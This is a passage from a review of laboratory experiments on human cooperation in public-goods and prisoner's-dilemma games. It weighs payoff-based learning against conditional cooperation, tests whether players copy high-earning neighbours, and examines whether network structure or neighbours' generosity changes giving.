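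The other result comes from ten games, with 255 participants, in which the return was above 1. Giving everything is then best for both the individual and the group, so selfish and generous players should both do it if they understand the game. The average first contribution was 66%. Generosity cannot explain the shortfall, though spite could explain some of it, since a player who gives nothing still ends up ahead of the others.

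Burton-Chellew and West also tested several versions of conditional cooperation against the data. They tried different definitions of unfairness, and models in which people are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good. Finally, they fitted all 14 combinations of group size, return and round number and picked the best, without a theoretical basis for the choice. In the best of the 14, the decline depended on both group size and return, but none of these models fitted as well as the learning model.

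This is good evidence, but it compares studies that differed in many ways besides group size and return, and it uses averages rather than individual choices. It also assumes that the proportion of conditional cooperators does not depend on group size or return. Burton-Chellew and West argue that if it did, the idea of stable social types would mean very little. That may be right, but some people could simply cooperate at a high return and not at a low one, and the analysis cannot exclude this.

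### Learning alone

In the black boxes described so far, all the members of a group were learning at once. When one player cut back, the others earned less and reacted, so part of the decline could have come from players unwittingly pushing one another down. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* removes this possibility by replacing the groupmates with computers that put in a random number of coins from 0 to 20 every round. In February 2020, 222 people in Oxford played with these computers. The paper compares them with the earlier 216 people and adds a 40-round version of the two harder games.

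The average contribution in the final round, out of 20 coins, was as follows.

| Game | Human partners, 16 rounds | Computer partners, 16 rounds | Computer partners, 40 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 players, return 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | not played |
| 3 players, return 0.8 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 players, return 0.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

None of the differences between playing with human and computer partners was significant. The computers contributed 10 coins on average throughout, so the people playing with them could not have been responding to a fall in anyone else's contributions. Their own contributions still fell to 4.7 coins in the easiest game.

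The 40-round games show how slow this kind of learning can be. After 16 rounds of the harder games, players were contributing about half their coins, as if they had learned nothing. After 40 rounds they were contributing about 30%, still well above the best answer of zero. Their stated beliefs also moved. Among players who thought there was a best number to contribute, the average number they named in the three-player game with a return of 0.8 fell from 8.9 after 16 rounds to 3.5 after 40. But only 24 of the 46 people in the long version named a number at all, and the rest played 40 rounds without concluding that any amount was best.

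These experiments show that people can learn from their own payoffs to give less when nobody else is involved, but not whether this happens when people know they are playing a game with others.

### Separating earnings from other people's choices

Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested this with a standard game and instructions. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds in 154 fixed groups of four. The groups differed only in what they saw after each round.

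| Shown after each round | Groups | Average fall per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' choices | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

The important comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Players who understand the game can work out their earnings from what their groupmates gave, so showing them their earnings tells them nothing new. Yet adding earnings made contributions fall 1.5 points a round faster. The comparison between the third and fourth rows is harder to interpret, because a player who sees only earnings could work backwards to what the others gave. Adding others' choices to earnings made no detectable difference.

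Burton-Chellew and Guérin also call the effect of seeing others' choices negligible, which is too strong a claim. The decline was 0.9 points a round faster when players saw others' choices than when they saw nothing, or nearly twice as fast. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 21 groups and the confidence interval extended to about 2.2 points, so the effect could still be as large as the one they found for earnings.

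Before and after the main game, everyone played one round with three computers that chose at random. The instructions made clear that nobody could benefit from a contribution. Even so, 82% of people gave something the first time, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. After the nine rounds of the main game, the average was between 27% and 35%, and it fell most among players who had seen their earnings. It also fell by about 9 percentage points among players who had seen nothing at all. They had no results to learn from, so they presumably reread the instructions or thought again. Some of the learning in these games therefore involves no exploration.

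At the end, the experimenters asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base their contribution on what others give. The correct answer is no, but 53% said yes, 19% said sometimes and 25% said no. When asked about their own motives, 54% of those surveyed chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

### How the other side replies

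One objection is that people may behave differently, for unknown reasons, when they play with computers or black boxes. The Lausanne design partly answers this, since the decision and instructions in its main game were standard. The computer rounds are more open to the objection. Burton-Chellew and West concede that such rounds cannot rule out a psychological urge to help even a computer, and a person might give out of habit without being confused about the money.

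A defender of conditional cooperation could also argue that displayed earnings may not be redundant. Players who already know that giving costs money may still feel the cost more when they see the figure on the screen. The faster decline would then show generous people who understood the game becoming discouraged. The computer rounds are evidence against this, because players who had seen their earnings also became better at keeping their money in those rounds, where generosity was irrelevant.

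The best positive evidence for social preferences comes from sorting players by type. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* reports an experiment that classified people as selfish or prosocial from their choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player knows what the first has done. The experimenters then grouped people by type and told everyone about the grouping. Prosocial groups cooperated 72% of the time and selfish groups 18%. Burton-Chellew and West warn that grouping cooperators together may change which choice earns the most, so that selfish learners would behave differently too. That warning has less force here, because the chance of another round was too low for purely selfish players to sustain cooperation. The gap of 54 percentage points is also hard to attribute to confusion, especially because a second player who has just seen the first one cooperate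 can easily see the cost of cooperating.

In the conditional-cooperation account, willingness to match others is a fixed preference, and the decline in contributions comes from changing expectations. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin, however, Andreozzi and colleagues found that this apparent preference weakens with experience.

The evidence seems to favour a mixture of the two accounts. The Lausanne and black-box experiments make it very likely that learning from earnings speeds up the decline, but they are much weaker evidence that people who match others' contributions are merely confused. *Payoff-based learning* also explains results outside this dispute. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* argues that people respond to signs of disapproval because these usually warn of a real cost, and should stop responding once they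 learn that no cost follows.

### From groups to networks

The measure of influence carries over to networks with a little arithmetic. With five neighbours, as in Suri and Watts's experiment, and a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 2), or 23%. In the two-choice game, the player controls kc out of a possible range of kc + kb. The number of neighbours cancels out:

influence = 1 / (1 + b/c)

This gives 33% when b/c is 2, 25% for Traulsen's payoffs, and 14% when b/c is 6. Theorists expect cooperation to survive on a network when b/c is high, which is also when it is hardest for players to notice from experience that defecting earns more. If cooperation lasts longer at a high b/c, slow learning could be part of the reason. Comparing fixed and reshuffled neighbours at the same b/c avoids this problem.

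On a network, players also learn less from seeing other people's earnings. In a group, whoever gives less always earns more in that round. On a network, each neighbour has a different set of neighbours, so a cooperator with generous neighbours can earn more than a defector with less generous ones, as in the two-row example on Traulsen's grid (€0.90 against €0.70). A player who compares earnings to find the better choice may therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

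The two accounts also differ on networks in a way they seldom do in groups. With Traulsen's payoffs, a defector's earnings drop from €0.70 to €0.40 when their only cooperating neighbour defects. A conditional cooperator then has even less reason to cooperate, but a dissatisfied trial-and-error learner may try cooperation, the only other choice. That switch would count as spontaneous, and some of the puzzling switches to cooperation among defectors may have started this way. Splitting the 1,400 cases in Traulsen's data by whether the defector's earnings had just fallen would test this.

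*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) offers some indirect support. Of the rules it compares in simulations, only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat choices that have paid well, reproduces the moody conditional cooperation that people show on networks.

The most direct laboratory evidence comes from an older paper, *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* (Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007). Kirchkamp and Nagel had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in neighbourhoods of different sizes and structures. They varied what the players could see and fitted a learning model to their choices. In one comparison, some players saw each neighbour's earnings, while others saw only the average earnings of nearby cooperators and of nearby defectors.

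If players simply copied whatever did best, they should have cooperated more on networks than in groups where everyone meets everyone, but Kirchkamp and Nagel found less cooperation in some neighbourhoods. They concluded that naive imitation may be negligible. An early version of the work, *Local and group interaction in prisoners' dilemma experiments*, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning drove behaviour and that strategic play appeared only under specific conditions. *No imitation*, a later version, distinguishes reinforcement from both reciprocity and copying, and again finds that imitation is often negligible. So players on these networks seem to have relied mostly on what their own choices had earned them, as players did in the black box.

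People played the same way whether they saw exact or average earnings. This is little evidence about what happens when payoffs are hidden, because both groups could see whether cooperators or defectors nearby were doing better. The evidence that people experiment more when they cannot see payoffs is weaker, such as Grujić and Lenaerts's finding that cooperation levels stayed more widely spread when neighbours' earnings were hidden. The idea is plausible, since a player who cannot look up what a choice earns has to try it to find out.

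Hiding payoffs may also affect how much people eventually cooperate. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, studied a competitive game without a network and found that people who could get information about their own payoffs became less cooperative in the long run. Players first relied on naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better-adapted ones. Those with more payoff information were less likely to switch to rules that favoured cooperation.

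## Do players copy the neighbours who earn most?

Many theories of cooperation on networks assume that players copy whichever neighbour earns most. About three-quarters of the choices in Traulsen's grid experiment fit this assumption, but most of the fit is misleading, because defectors usually earn the most and so almost any defection looks like copying. Better tests suggest that people respond to their neighbours' earnings when they can see them, mainly when the gap is large, but rarely pay to see them.

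### Two copying rules

The simplest rule is to always copy last round's best earner, whether that neighbour is ahead by one cent or one euro.

The Fermi rule, named after a formula of the same shape in physics, makes copying a matter of probability. A player adopts a neighbour's choice with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔπ))

where Δπ is the neighbour's earnings minus the player's own, and β sets how strongly payoff gaps matter. If β is 0, the player switches half the time whatever the gap. As β becomes very large, the rule turns into always copying the better earner.

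In most models, players compare themselves with a neighbour picked at random. Experimenters can't tell which neighbour a real player had in mind, so Traulsen and colleagues used the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite choice. With earnings in euros, the curve that best fitted their fixed groups had β = 1.20 ± 0.25. For an earnings gap Δπ of €0.40, βΔπ is 0.48, so the chance of switching is 1/(1 + exp(−0.48)), or 62%.

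| Neighbour's earnings minus the player's own | Chance of switching |
| --- | --- |
| −€0.40 | 38% |
| €0.00 | 50% |
| €0.40 | 62% |
| €0.80 | 72% |
| €1.60 | 87% |

The last row is the largest gap the game allowed, between a defector with four cooperating neighbours and a cooperator with none. Even then, the fitted rule leaves a 13% chance that the player won't copy. (The value of β depends on the unit of money. It would be 0.012 with earnings in cents, so values from different experiments can't be compared until they are converted.)

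Traulsen and colleagues also fitted separate curves for cooperators and defectors, after allowing for spontaneous switches. When the two earnings were equal, the copying part of the formula gave cooperators a 53% chance of switching and defectors a 31% chance. A rule based only on the payoff gap cannot explain this difference.

### Why defecting looks like copying

Defectors on Traulsen's grid rarely earn less than the cooperators next to them because defecting adds €0.40 to a player's payoff, while each cooperating neighbour adds €0.30. A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector only with at least two more cooperating neighbours than the defector has.

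It is very hard for a cooperator to earn more than a defector next to it. The cooperator has at most three cooperating neighbours, since its fourth neighbour is the defector, and the defector has at least one, since it is next to the cooperator. The cooperator earns more only if it has exactly three and the defector has exactly one. If 27% of players cooperate and they are scattered at random, the chance of this is 0.27³ × 0.73³, which is less than 1%.

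Grujić and colleagues found that players' choices matched the last choice of their best-paid neighbour about 75% of the time. Players who ignore their neighbours could produce a similar figure. If 75% of choices are defections and the best-paid neighbour is a defector 95% of the time, a player's choice will match that neighbour's by chance in 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of cases.

To find out how much of the matching was accidental, Grujić and colleagues ran a randomisation test. They kept every player's choices but shuffled who was next to whom, so that nobody could have copied their new "neighbours", and counted the matches again. They repeated this 10,000 times to get the range expected without copying. The real figure was slightly above that range, both in the groups with fixed neighbours and in those with reshuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

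So players did take some notice of their neighbours, but the effect was small. The same test on the data from *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* had also found a small excess, but it wasn't significant. Grujić and colleagues point out that the experiments differed in sample size, grid, payoffs and number of neighbours, any of which might explain the disagreement. The excess needn't come from copying success. Shuffling breaks every link between a player and their neighbours, so the test would also pick up people who defect because a neighbour defected against them.

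The rising Fermi curve has a similar problem, because it could appear even if nobody copied success. If everyone cooperated at random 27% of the time, regardless of earnings, players who cooperated last round would switch 73% of the time and players who defected would switch 27% of the time. Cooperators usually see a defector who earned more, and defectors usually see a cooperator who earned less. Switching would therefore be common when the neighbour had earned more and rare when the neighbour had earned less, just as it would be if players were copying success. If the earnings gaps were about €0.80 in each direction, the fitted β would be about 1.2, the value Traulsen and colleagues found.

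Fitting cooperators and defectors separately removes this illusion. The β values were lower, at 0.67 ± 0.28 for cooperators and 0.99 ± 0.23 for defectors, but still above zero. The cooperators' value may have another explanation, though. A cooperator whose neighbours mostly defect earns little, which widens the earnings gap, and might defect out of disappointment or to avoid being exploited again, without comparing earnings.

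Whatever its cause, this pattern of switching doesn't help cooperation on a network. Grujić and colleagues simulated players who followed the fitted Fermi rule, including spontaneous switches, and found the same level of cooperation with fixed neighbours as with reshuffled ones, even on much larger grids.

### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

A more direct test is to hide neighbours' earnings, which should change players' behaviour if they copy success. Grujić and Lenaerts did this with 144 people, mostly students at two universities in Brussels, in nine groups of 16. Everyone saw the payoff table, their own earnings and the choices of their four neighbours. Players in five groups also saw each neighbour's earnings. Players in the other four did not, and couldn't work them out because they depended on the choices of people who were not on their screen. To avoid loaded words, players chose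 between blue, which meant cooperating, and yellow, which meant defecting.

Two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors earned 1 point each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator earned nothing. These payoffs favour cooperators more than Traulsen's do, because a cooperator needs only one more cooperating neighbour than a defector to earn more. Defectors still earned significantly more than cooperators on average in both treatments.

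The treatments differed significantly in how players switched choices, but not in how cooperation or earnings were distributed across players. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a formula for the chance that a player changes their choice, given the gap between their payoff and their neighbours'.

| Payoff gap in points (positive if the neighbour earned more) | Neighbours' earnings hidden | Neighbours' earnings shown |
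| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 24% | 18% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 35% | 44% |
| 20 | 41% | 60% |

When the gap was small, it made little difference whether players could see it. When it was large, players who saw it were much more likely to switch, and players who saw that they were well ahead were more likely to stay put.

In the column for hidden earnings, players still switched more often as the gap widened, though the rise was only about 40% as steep as when they could see the gap. They must have been reacting to something that goes along with the gap, such as their own low earnings or their neighbours' defections. Researchers who always displayed earnings would count all of this as copying. The effect of seeing the earnings is the difference between the two columns.

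Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people imitate more successful neighbours if they have the information. They concede that a stronger emotional response to being behind could produce the same result. Looking only at defectors who see a cooperator earning more could separate the two explanations, because someone who copies success should cooperate, while someone who is annoyed at falling behind has no reason to. Their formula pools switches to cooperation with switches to defection, so it can't distinguish between the explanations.

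The statistics also make the result look firmer than it is, because the analysis treats all 7,200 decisions as independent, although they came from 144 people who influenced one another within nine groups. A second formula has the same problem. It suggests that showing earnings reduced cooperation from roughly 40% to 33% in the middle of the game, but comparing the players as individuals showed no significant difference. Still, a drop like this would make sense if people copied success.

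### Why copying success lowers cooperation

Suppose four players have 10 units each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they give and shares it equally among them. In a group like this, without a network, whoever gives least always earns most.

| Player | Gives | Earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 13 |
| C | 4 | 17 |
| D | 0 | 21 |

If everyone copies D, everyone gives nothing and earns 10, which is less than even A, the most generous and lowest-paid player, earned before. Copying the top earner fails here because D's earnings came from the other three players, which can't be seen by comparing earnings within the group. If everyone instead copied the average contribution, they would each give 5.5 and earn 15.5, and total giving would stay the same. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether people copy the most successful player or the most common behaviour.

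On a network, copying the neighbours who earn most can help cooperators, but only where they are already clustered. Such clusters are rare when cooperation is at 27%.

### Success or popularity?

An experiment can test whether players would rather follow the majority or the most successful only if it shows them what both did. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*. Their 286 online participants played in groups of four for six rounds, and could give up to 10 units a round to a pot that was doubled and shared. Some players saw nothing about the rest of their group. The others could see the group's average contribution, the highest earner's contribution, and the contribution of whoever had scored best in a pre-game quiz about how social groups work. The researchers called this third kind of information prestige.

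Half of the design used the usual public-goods payoffs. In the other half, everyone lost all their points for the round if the pot held fewer than 10 units, so even a selfish player could sometimes do better by contributing.

Watson and colleagues compared eight statistical models of how much people gave, covering every combination of the three influences. They scored the models by how well each should predict new data and converted the scores into weights that add up to 1. The four models that included copying the highest earner had a combined weight of 0.69, compared with 0.10 for the four that included following the average. The version of the game didn't seem to affect which influence people followed.

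This favours success over popularity, but the evidence is weak. The model in which nobody learned from anyone had a weight of 0.14, and the difference between its score and the best model's could easily be noise. Only 28% of the players who answered a question about it afterwards reported using the social information. Watson and colleagues describe the effect as small and conclude that most of the variation came from how willing people were to give in the first place.

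Simulations by Watson and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. When simulated players copied one another at the rates estimated from the experiment, the average contribution settled at about 5.7 out of 10 and stayed there for 100 rounds. It fell towards zero only when the underlying willingness to give also spread according to how much it earned. That is a much stronger kind of copying, more like a change in a player's character than in their next contribution.

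Players who saw social information gave less. In the usual public-goods version, they gave an estimated average of 4.9 units, compared with 6.1 for players who saw none. This could be because they copied high earners or because they learned that others were giving less than they had expected. Watson and colleagues also mention the second explanation.

They also cite earlier experiments in which players of cooperation games copied successful players more readily than they followed the majority, and reduced their contributions. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, by contrast, the experimenters told participants that either the majority or the highest earner had behaved spitefully, neutrally or altruistically. People who heard about spite were less altruistic than people who heard about altruism, but it made no difference whether the example came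 from the majority or the highest earner.

This design avoids a problem with the public-goods game, where the highest earner is always selfish, so a player who follows them might be copying success or might just want an excuse to keep the money. In this experiment the highest earner could be altruistic, and success had no extra influence on players. However, the game was about spite, so the result may not carry over to giving.

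In *Reciprocity in groups*, Kurzban and DeScioli let players of a public-goods game choose whether to see the lowest, median or highest contribution before deciding on their own. Players who matched others' giving looked for the median, free riders looked for the highest, and altruists had no consistent preference. Anyone trying to copy the best earner should have wanted to see the lowest contribution, because the player who gave least earned most, but none of the three types favoured it. The free riders may have wanted to know how much they could gain from others' generosity.

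### What players look up when they have to pay

Most network experiments show players their neighbours' earnings for free. In *Learning in network games* (Kovářík, Mengel and Romero, 2018), players had to ask for them. Across all treatments, 442 students in Maastricht and Bilbao took part. Most played for 20 rounds on networks of eight people, choosing one of four actions each round to use against all their neighbours. In some treatments they started each round knowing nothing, not even their own earnings. Each piece of information about actions or earnings cost 1 unit, while a round's play usually earned 10 to 70 units. A map of part of the network cost 10 units, but players then kept it.

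Kovářík and colleagues had to charge a small price for information to learn which information players used. When it was free in one treatment, players requested nearly all of it nearly every time. With a price, they requested their neighbours' past actions 40% to 50% of the time, their own earnings 30% to 50% of the time, and their neighbours' earnings only 8% to 12% of the time.

Kovářík and colleagues sorted players into four types according to both their requests and their choices:

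- Reinforcement learners repeat the actions that have earned them the most so far. They need to know only their own past earnings.
- Best responders choose whatever would have earned most against their neighbours' last actions. They need to know those actions.
- Payoff imitators choose the action that earned most in the neighbourhood last round. They need to know their neighbours' actions and earnings.
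- Forward-looking players try to predict what their neighbours will do next, and so need to know about their neighbours' neighbours.

Almost everyone fitted one of the first two types, and the study found almost no evidence of imitation. But when Kovářík and colleagues ignored the information requests and estimated the types from choices alone, imitators appeared in every treatment. They made up 4% to 23% of players in the treatments where players had to buy all their information, and 20% to 53% where players knew the network from the start. Most of these apparent imitators could not have been copying success, because they had not looked at anyone else's earnings. Grujić and colleagues found the same illusion, but here it appeared in a game with four actions, where rules should be easier to tell apart than with two.

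The main limitation is that players in most treatments did best by choosing a different action from their neighbours, so they had good reason not to imitate. If one player chose A and a neighbour chose B, the first earned 40 and the second 70. If the first player then copied the neighbour, both would earn only 10. Kovářík and colleagues therefore ran three treatments in which players gained by matching their neighbours, and found no evidence of imitation there either. Neither game is a public-goods game, so it remains possible that people look at each other's earnings more when they suspect that someone is exploiting them.

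Charging for information did not change the results much either. Players who saw everything for free chose each of the four actions about as often as players who had to pay, which suggests that the paying players were buying the information they needed.

Players with more neighbours relied on simpler rules more often. Where people had to buy all their information, Kovářík and colleagues classed 54% of those with one neighbour as reinforcement learners, compared with 65% of those with several. Where people knew the network from the start, the figures were 23% and 41%. This makes sense, because a reinforcement learner only has to remember one number however many neighbours there are, while a best responder has to weigh up every neighbour's action. The first comparison is shaky, because the reinforcement learners with one neighbour bought the information their rule required only 13% of the time.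 If the pattern holds, a player with four neighbours on a grid would be more likely to rely on their own earnings than a player in a pair.

The low demand for information about neighbours' earnings seems to conflict with the Brussels experiment, where seeing those earnings changed how people switched. The two results are compatible if people react to earnings they are shown but don't think the information is worth paying for.

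In some settings, people do prefer to learn from those who succeed. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* studied people who could choose whom to watch while they learned which options paid best. Most preferred partners who performed well to partners who made noisier choices, although in theory they could have learned more from the noisy ones. Those who preferred the high performers also copied actions more. In such a task, what works for someone else should also work for the watcher, whereas on a network a neighbour's earnings are a less reliable guide.

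### Copying as an explanation of the Cambridge results

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, used copying to explain why players depart from what economic theory predicts. They put groups of 25 people on a network for 40 rounds, with positions reassigned at random each round. Each player picked an effort between 0 and 40 and earned

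effort × (10 + s × the neighbours' total effort) − effort²/2

where s was either 0.1, so that each neighbour's effort made the player's own more worthwhile, or −0.1, so that it made it less so. After every round, players saw what all 25 people had done and earned.

In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing only their own effort, each player's effort is ten times their Bonacich centrality. This score adds up a player's direct and indirect connections, giving less weight to longer routes. Direct links lower the score when the parameter s is negative. One of the two networks had a core of five well-connected players and 20 players on the edge. With s at 0.1, equilibrium effort was 25 for core players and 12.5 for the others. In the last ten rounds, core players chose about 21.3 and the others about 12.9.

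Copying can account for the gap in the core. Suppose that everyone is in equilibrium and one core player cuts their effort from 25 to 22. That player's earnings fall from 312.5 to 308, but the other four core players benefit less from their neighbour's effort, and their earnings fall further, to 305. The player who cut back now earns the most of the five. If the others copy the best earner among people in the same position, they will cut back too, although all of them will end up poorer. As in the four-player example, copying favours players who hurt their neighbours more than themselves. Choi and colleagues calculated that effort should settle at 21.2 in the core and 12.1 at the edge.

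They then built a more general model, because no two players in their second, random network had the same centrality. Each player in this model moves to a weighted average of everyone's last effort, with more weight on players who earned more and on players with a similar number of neighbours. Choi and colleagues measured how steeply effort rose with the equilibrium prediction, where a slope of 1 means perfect agreement.

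| Network | s | Slope among real players | Slope in the copying model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core and edge | −0.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Core and edge | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random | −0.1 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In all four cases, both the players and the model responded less to their position than they would in equilibrium. Players who made the best reply to their neighbours' last efforts, with random errors added, would have produced a slope of about 1. Copying also predicted individual choices better than best replies did. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to the same data, so some of this agreement is unsurprising. The match in the last row also isn't very close.

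The strongest evidence against their explanation comes from their own follow-up experiment. They repeated the four treatments, showing everyone's efforts but hiding other players' earnings. If people had been copying high earners, hiding earnings should have moved their play towards equilibrium. Play moved closer in some treatments and further away in others, and the slope stayed below 1 in all four. Fixing people's positions for the whole game didn't consistently bring play closer to equilibrium either.

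Choi and colleagues still present copying the highest earners as the best explanation for their main results, and it may be part of the answer. But players who couldn't see who was earning most departed from the theory in much the same way. The part of the model that could still explain this is players' tendency to do what people in similar positions are doing, whether or not it pays.

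## Do players cooperate when their neighbours do, and does it spread?

Players usually give more when their neighbours give more, and less when they give less. This is known as conditional cooperation, and Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, call it the most common behaviour in social dilemmas. Many theorists have concluded from it that cooperation should last longer on tightly knit networks, where a player's neighbours are also linked to each other and can keep each other giving. They have also concluded that generosity should spread along a chain of links to people who never saw the original act. Suri and Watts tested both predictions and found no support for either.

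### Five networks, 23 games

In Suri and Watts's experiment, 24 players each had five neighbours and could give up to 10 points in each of ten rounds, at a return of 0.4. The networks differed only in how the links were arranged, from four separate cliques of six fully linked players to a random graph.

The clustering coefficient in the table is the share of possible links among a player's neighbours that exist. The average distance is the mean number of links between two players who can reach each other. The last column comes from the later games with computer players.

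| Network | Clustering | Average distance | All-human games | Extra points from humans per extra point from computer players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.04 |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 | 1.09 |
| Ring of near-cliques | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 | 1.38 |
| Small world | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Random graph | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 | 1.00 |

In the 23 all-human games, contributions declined similarly on every network. Suri and Watts compared the five networks in each round separately, and even the largest difference, in round 8, was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The spread of individual contributions was also similar across networks. With only three or four games on most networks, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two games on the ring had unusually high contributions, so Suri and Watts ran extra games on that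 network to compensate.

Games with high contributions in the first round also tended to have high contributions later. First-round choices can't depend on the network, because nobody has yet seen what anyone else does. If a game happens to start with a few generous players, its high contributions ten rounds later can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the network.

Suri and Watts give opposite accounts of the main earlier experiment, Cassar's (2007) *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*. In their introduction, they say contributions were higher on small-world networks, which combine high clustering with short distances. Later they say cooperation on these networks was significantly lower. The second account is correct. According to Cassar's abstract, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was hard to reach on all three networks and lowest on the small-world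 ones. Small-world networks did better only in a different game, where players gain by coordinating on the same choice, which may explain the confusion.

Suri and Watts doubt that even the lower figure is real. Cassar tested three groups of 18 people on each network and compared their totals over 80 rounds. The gap between networks was about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end, so it may reflect who happened to start out cooperative. The statistical effects of clustering and distance also disappeared once Cassar controlled for the session. So the two experiments are probably consistent, and neither gives good evidence that tightly knit networks increase cooperation.

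### Neighbours who always give, or never do

The lack of a network effect could mean that the players were not conditional cooperators. To check this, Suri and Watts ran 30 more games in which computers secretly played four of the 24 positions. In 13 games these "seeds" gave all 10 points every round, and in 17 they gave nothing. On four of the five networks, every human had exactly one seed as a neighbour, and this was nearly true on the random graph.

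On all five networks, the humans gave more when the seeds were generous and less when they were not. Since the experimenters controlled the seeds, this is good evidence that neighbours' giving affects a player's own. But the effect was no larger on the tightly knit networks. It was about the same in the cliques as on the random graph, which has less than a tenth as many triangles (three players all linked to each other).

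The last column of the table gives the rough size of the effect. In the cliques, for each point a seed gave beyond what a human in that position would have given, the 20 humans together gave 1.04 extra points. The average over the five networks is 1.06. Each seed had five neighbours, so each neighbour gave about 0.2 of a point more for every extra point from the seed.

Suri and Watts then ran 20 games to see whether generosity travels further. They used four generous seeds again but placed them in two adjacent pairs, so that some humans had two seeds as neighbours and others were two links away from any seed. (The cliques have no players two links apart, so they left them out.)

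Players next to two seeds gave more than players next to none, but less than players next to one. Suri and Watts suggest that so much generosity invites free-riding. However, the financial temptation is no greater, because keeping a point always gains the player 0.6, whatever the neighbours do. The difference could be psychological, if people feel that a well-funded neighbourhood doesn't need their money. It could also come from learning, because two neighbours who never change their contributions make it easier for a player to notice that giving less raises earnings. The games being compared were also run in different weeks, so the panel could have become less generous with practice, but Suri and Watts checked this and found that average contributions had, if anything, risen slightly.

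Players two links from the seeds gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in the all-human games. Suri and Watts concluded that generosity influences only direct neighbours. If so, someone who wants to raise giving by subsidising a few people should spread them out. Suri and Watts count this kind of subsidy as cost-effective on four of the five networks, though on the random graph it only broke even.

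### Why following in both directions cancels out

Suri and Watts attribute the lack of a network effect to conditional cooperation, because neighbours in tightly knit networks reinforce low giving as readily as high. They compared pairs of players and found that being linked made two players' contributions more alike, as did sharing a seed as a neighbour.

A small calculation shows why the two should balance. Suppose everyone has five neighbours and gives 90% of what those neighbours gave on average in the last round. Each contribution counts in exactly five people's averages, so the average of those averages equals the overall average. Average giving therefore falls by 10% a round on any such network.

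For example, suppose 12 players give 10 points each and 12 give nothing. If the generous players fill two cliques and the others fill the other two, the generous players each give 9 in the next round and the others give 0, an average of 4.5. If the same players are scattered so that everyone sees about half of their neighbours giving, everyone gives about 4.5 in the next round. The network affects which players give similar amounts, but not the total.

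The calculation holds only if everyone has the same number of neighbours and responds in proportion to those neighbours' contributions. If players instead matched their neighbours' average only up to 5 points, the separated players would next give 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, while the scattered players would all give about 5. Tight clusters would then lower contributions, because players in a generous clique would not match giving above 5 points. The weak response to a second seed suggests that real players' responses also level off, but the effect was too small to show up in the 23 all-human games.

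Similar results hold for games in which players either cooperate or defect. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated a population with the mix of types seen in experiments: people who nearly always defect, a few who nearly always cooperate, and a majority who respond to their neighbours. Cooperation settled at the same level on very different networks and in a population with no network. The network may matter only for some payoffs. Rand and colleagues found stable cooperation on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, which it did not in Suri and Watts's games.

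### Does generosity travel three links?

Fowler and Christakis had reported a year before Suri and Watts, in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (2010), that cooperation spreads to people up to three links away. They reanalysed an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played a public-goods game in groups of four for six rounds. Each player received 20 units a round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every group member. The groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so players could not repay a particular person or build a reputation with them.

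Fowler and Christakis treated two people as linked if they had been in the same group in the previous round. Suppose F and E share a group in round 1, and E and A share one in round 2. A never meets F or sees what F gave. If F's generosity in round 1 makes E more generous in round 2, and this makes A more generous in round 3, then F has influenced A from two links away.

For each extra unit that a groupmate gave, a player gave 0.19 more in the next round, with a new group. The effect persisted, at between 0.08 and 0.17 in each later round. The initial 0.19 is close to the direct effect of 0.2 in Suri and Watts's games with seeds. For each extra unit that a groupmate's earlier groupmate gave, the player gave 0.07 more two rounds after that contribution. Adding up every statistically significant effect, Fowler and Christakis calculated that an extra unit in round 1 leads other people to give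 about 3 more units by the end of the game. Low giving spreads the same way.

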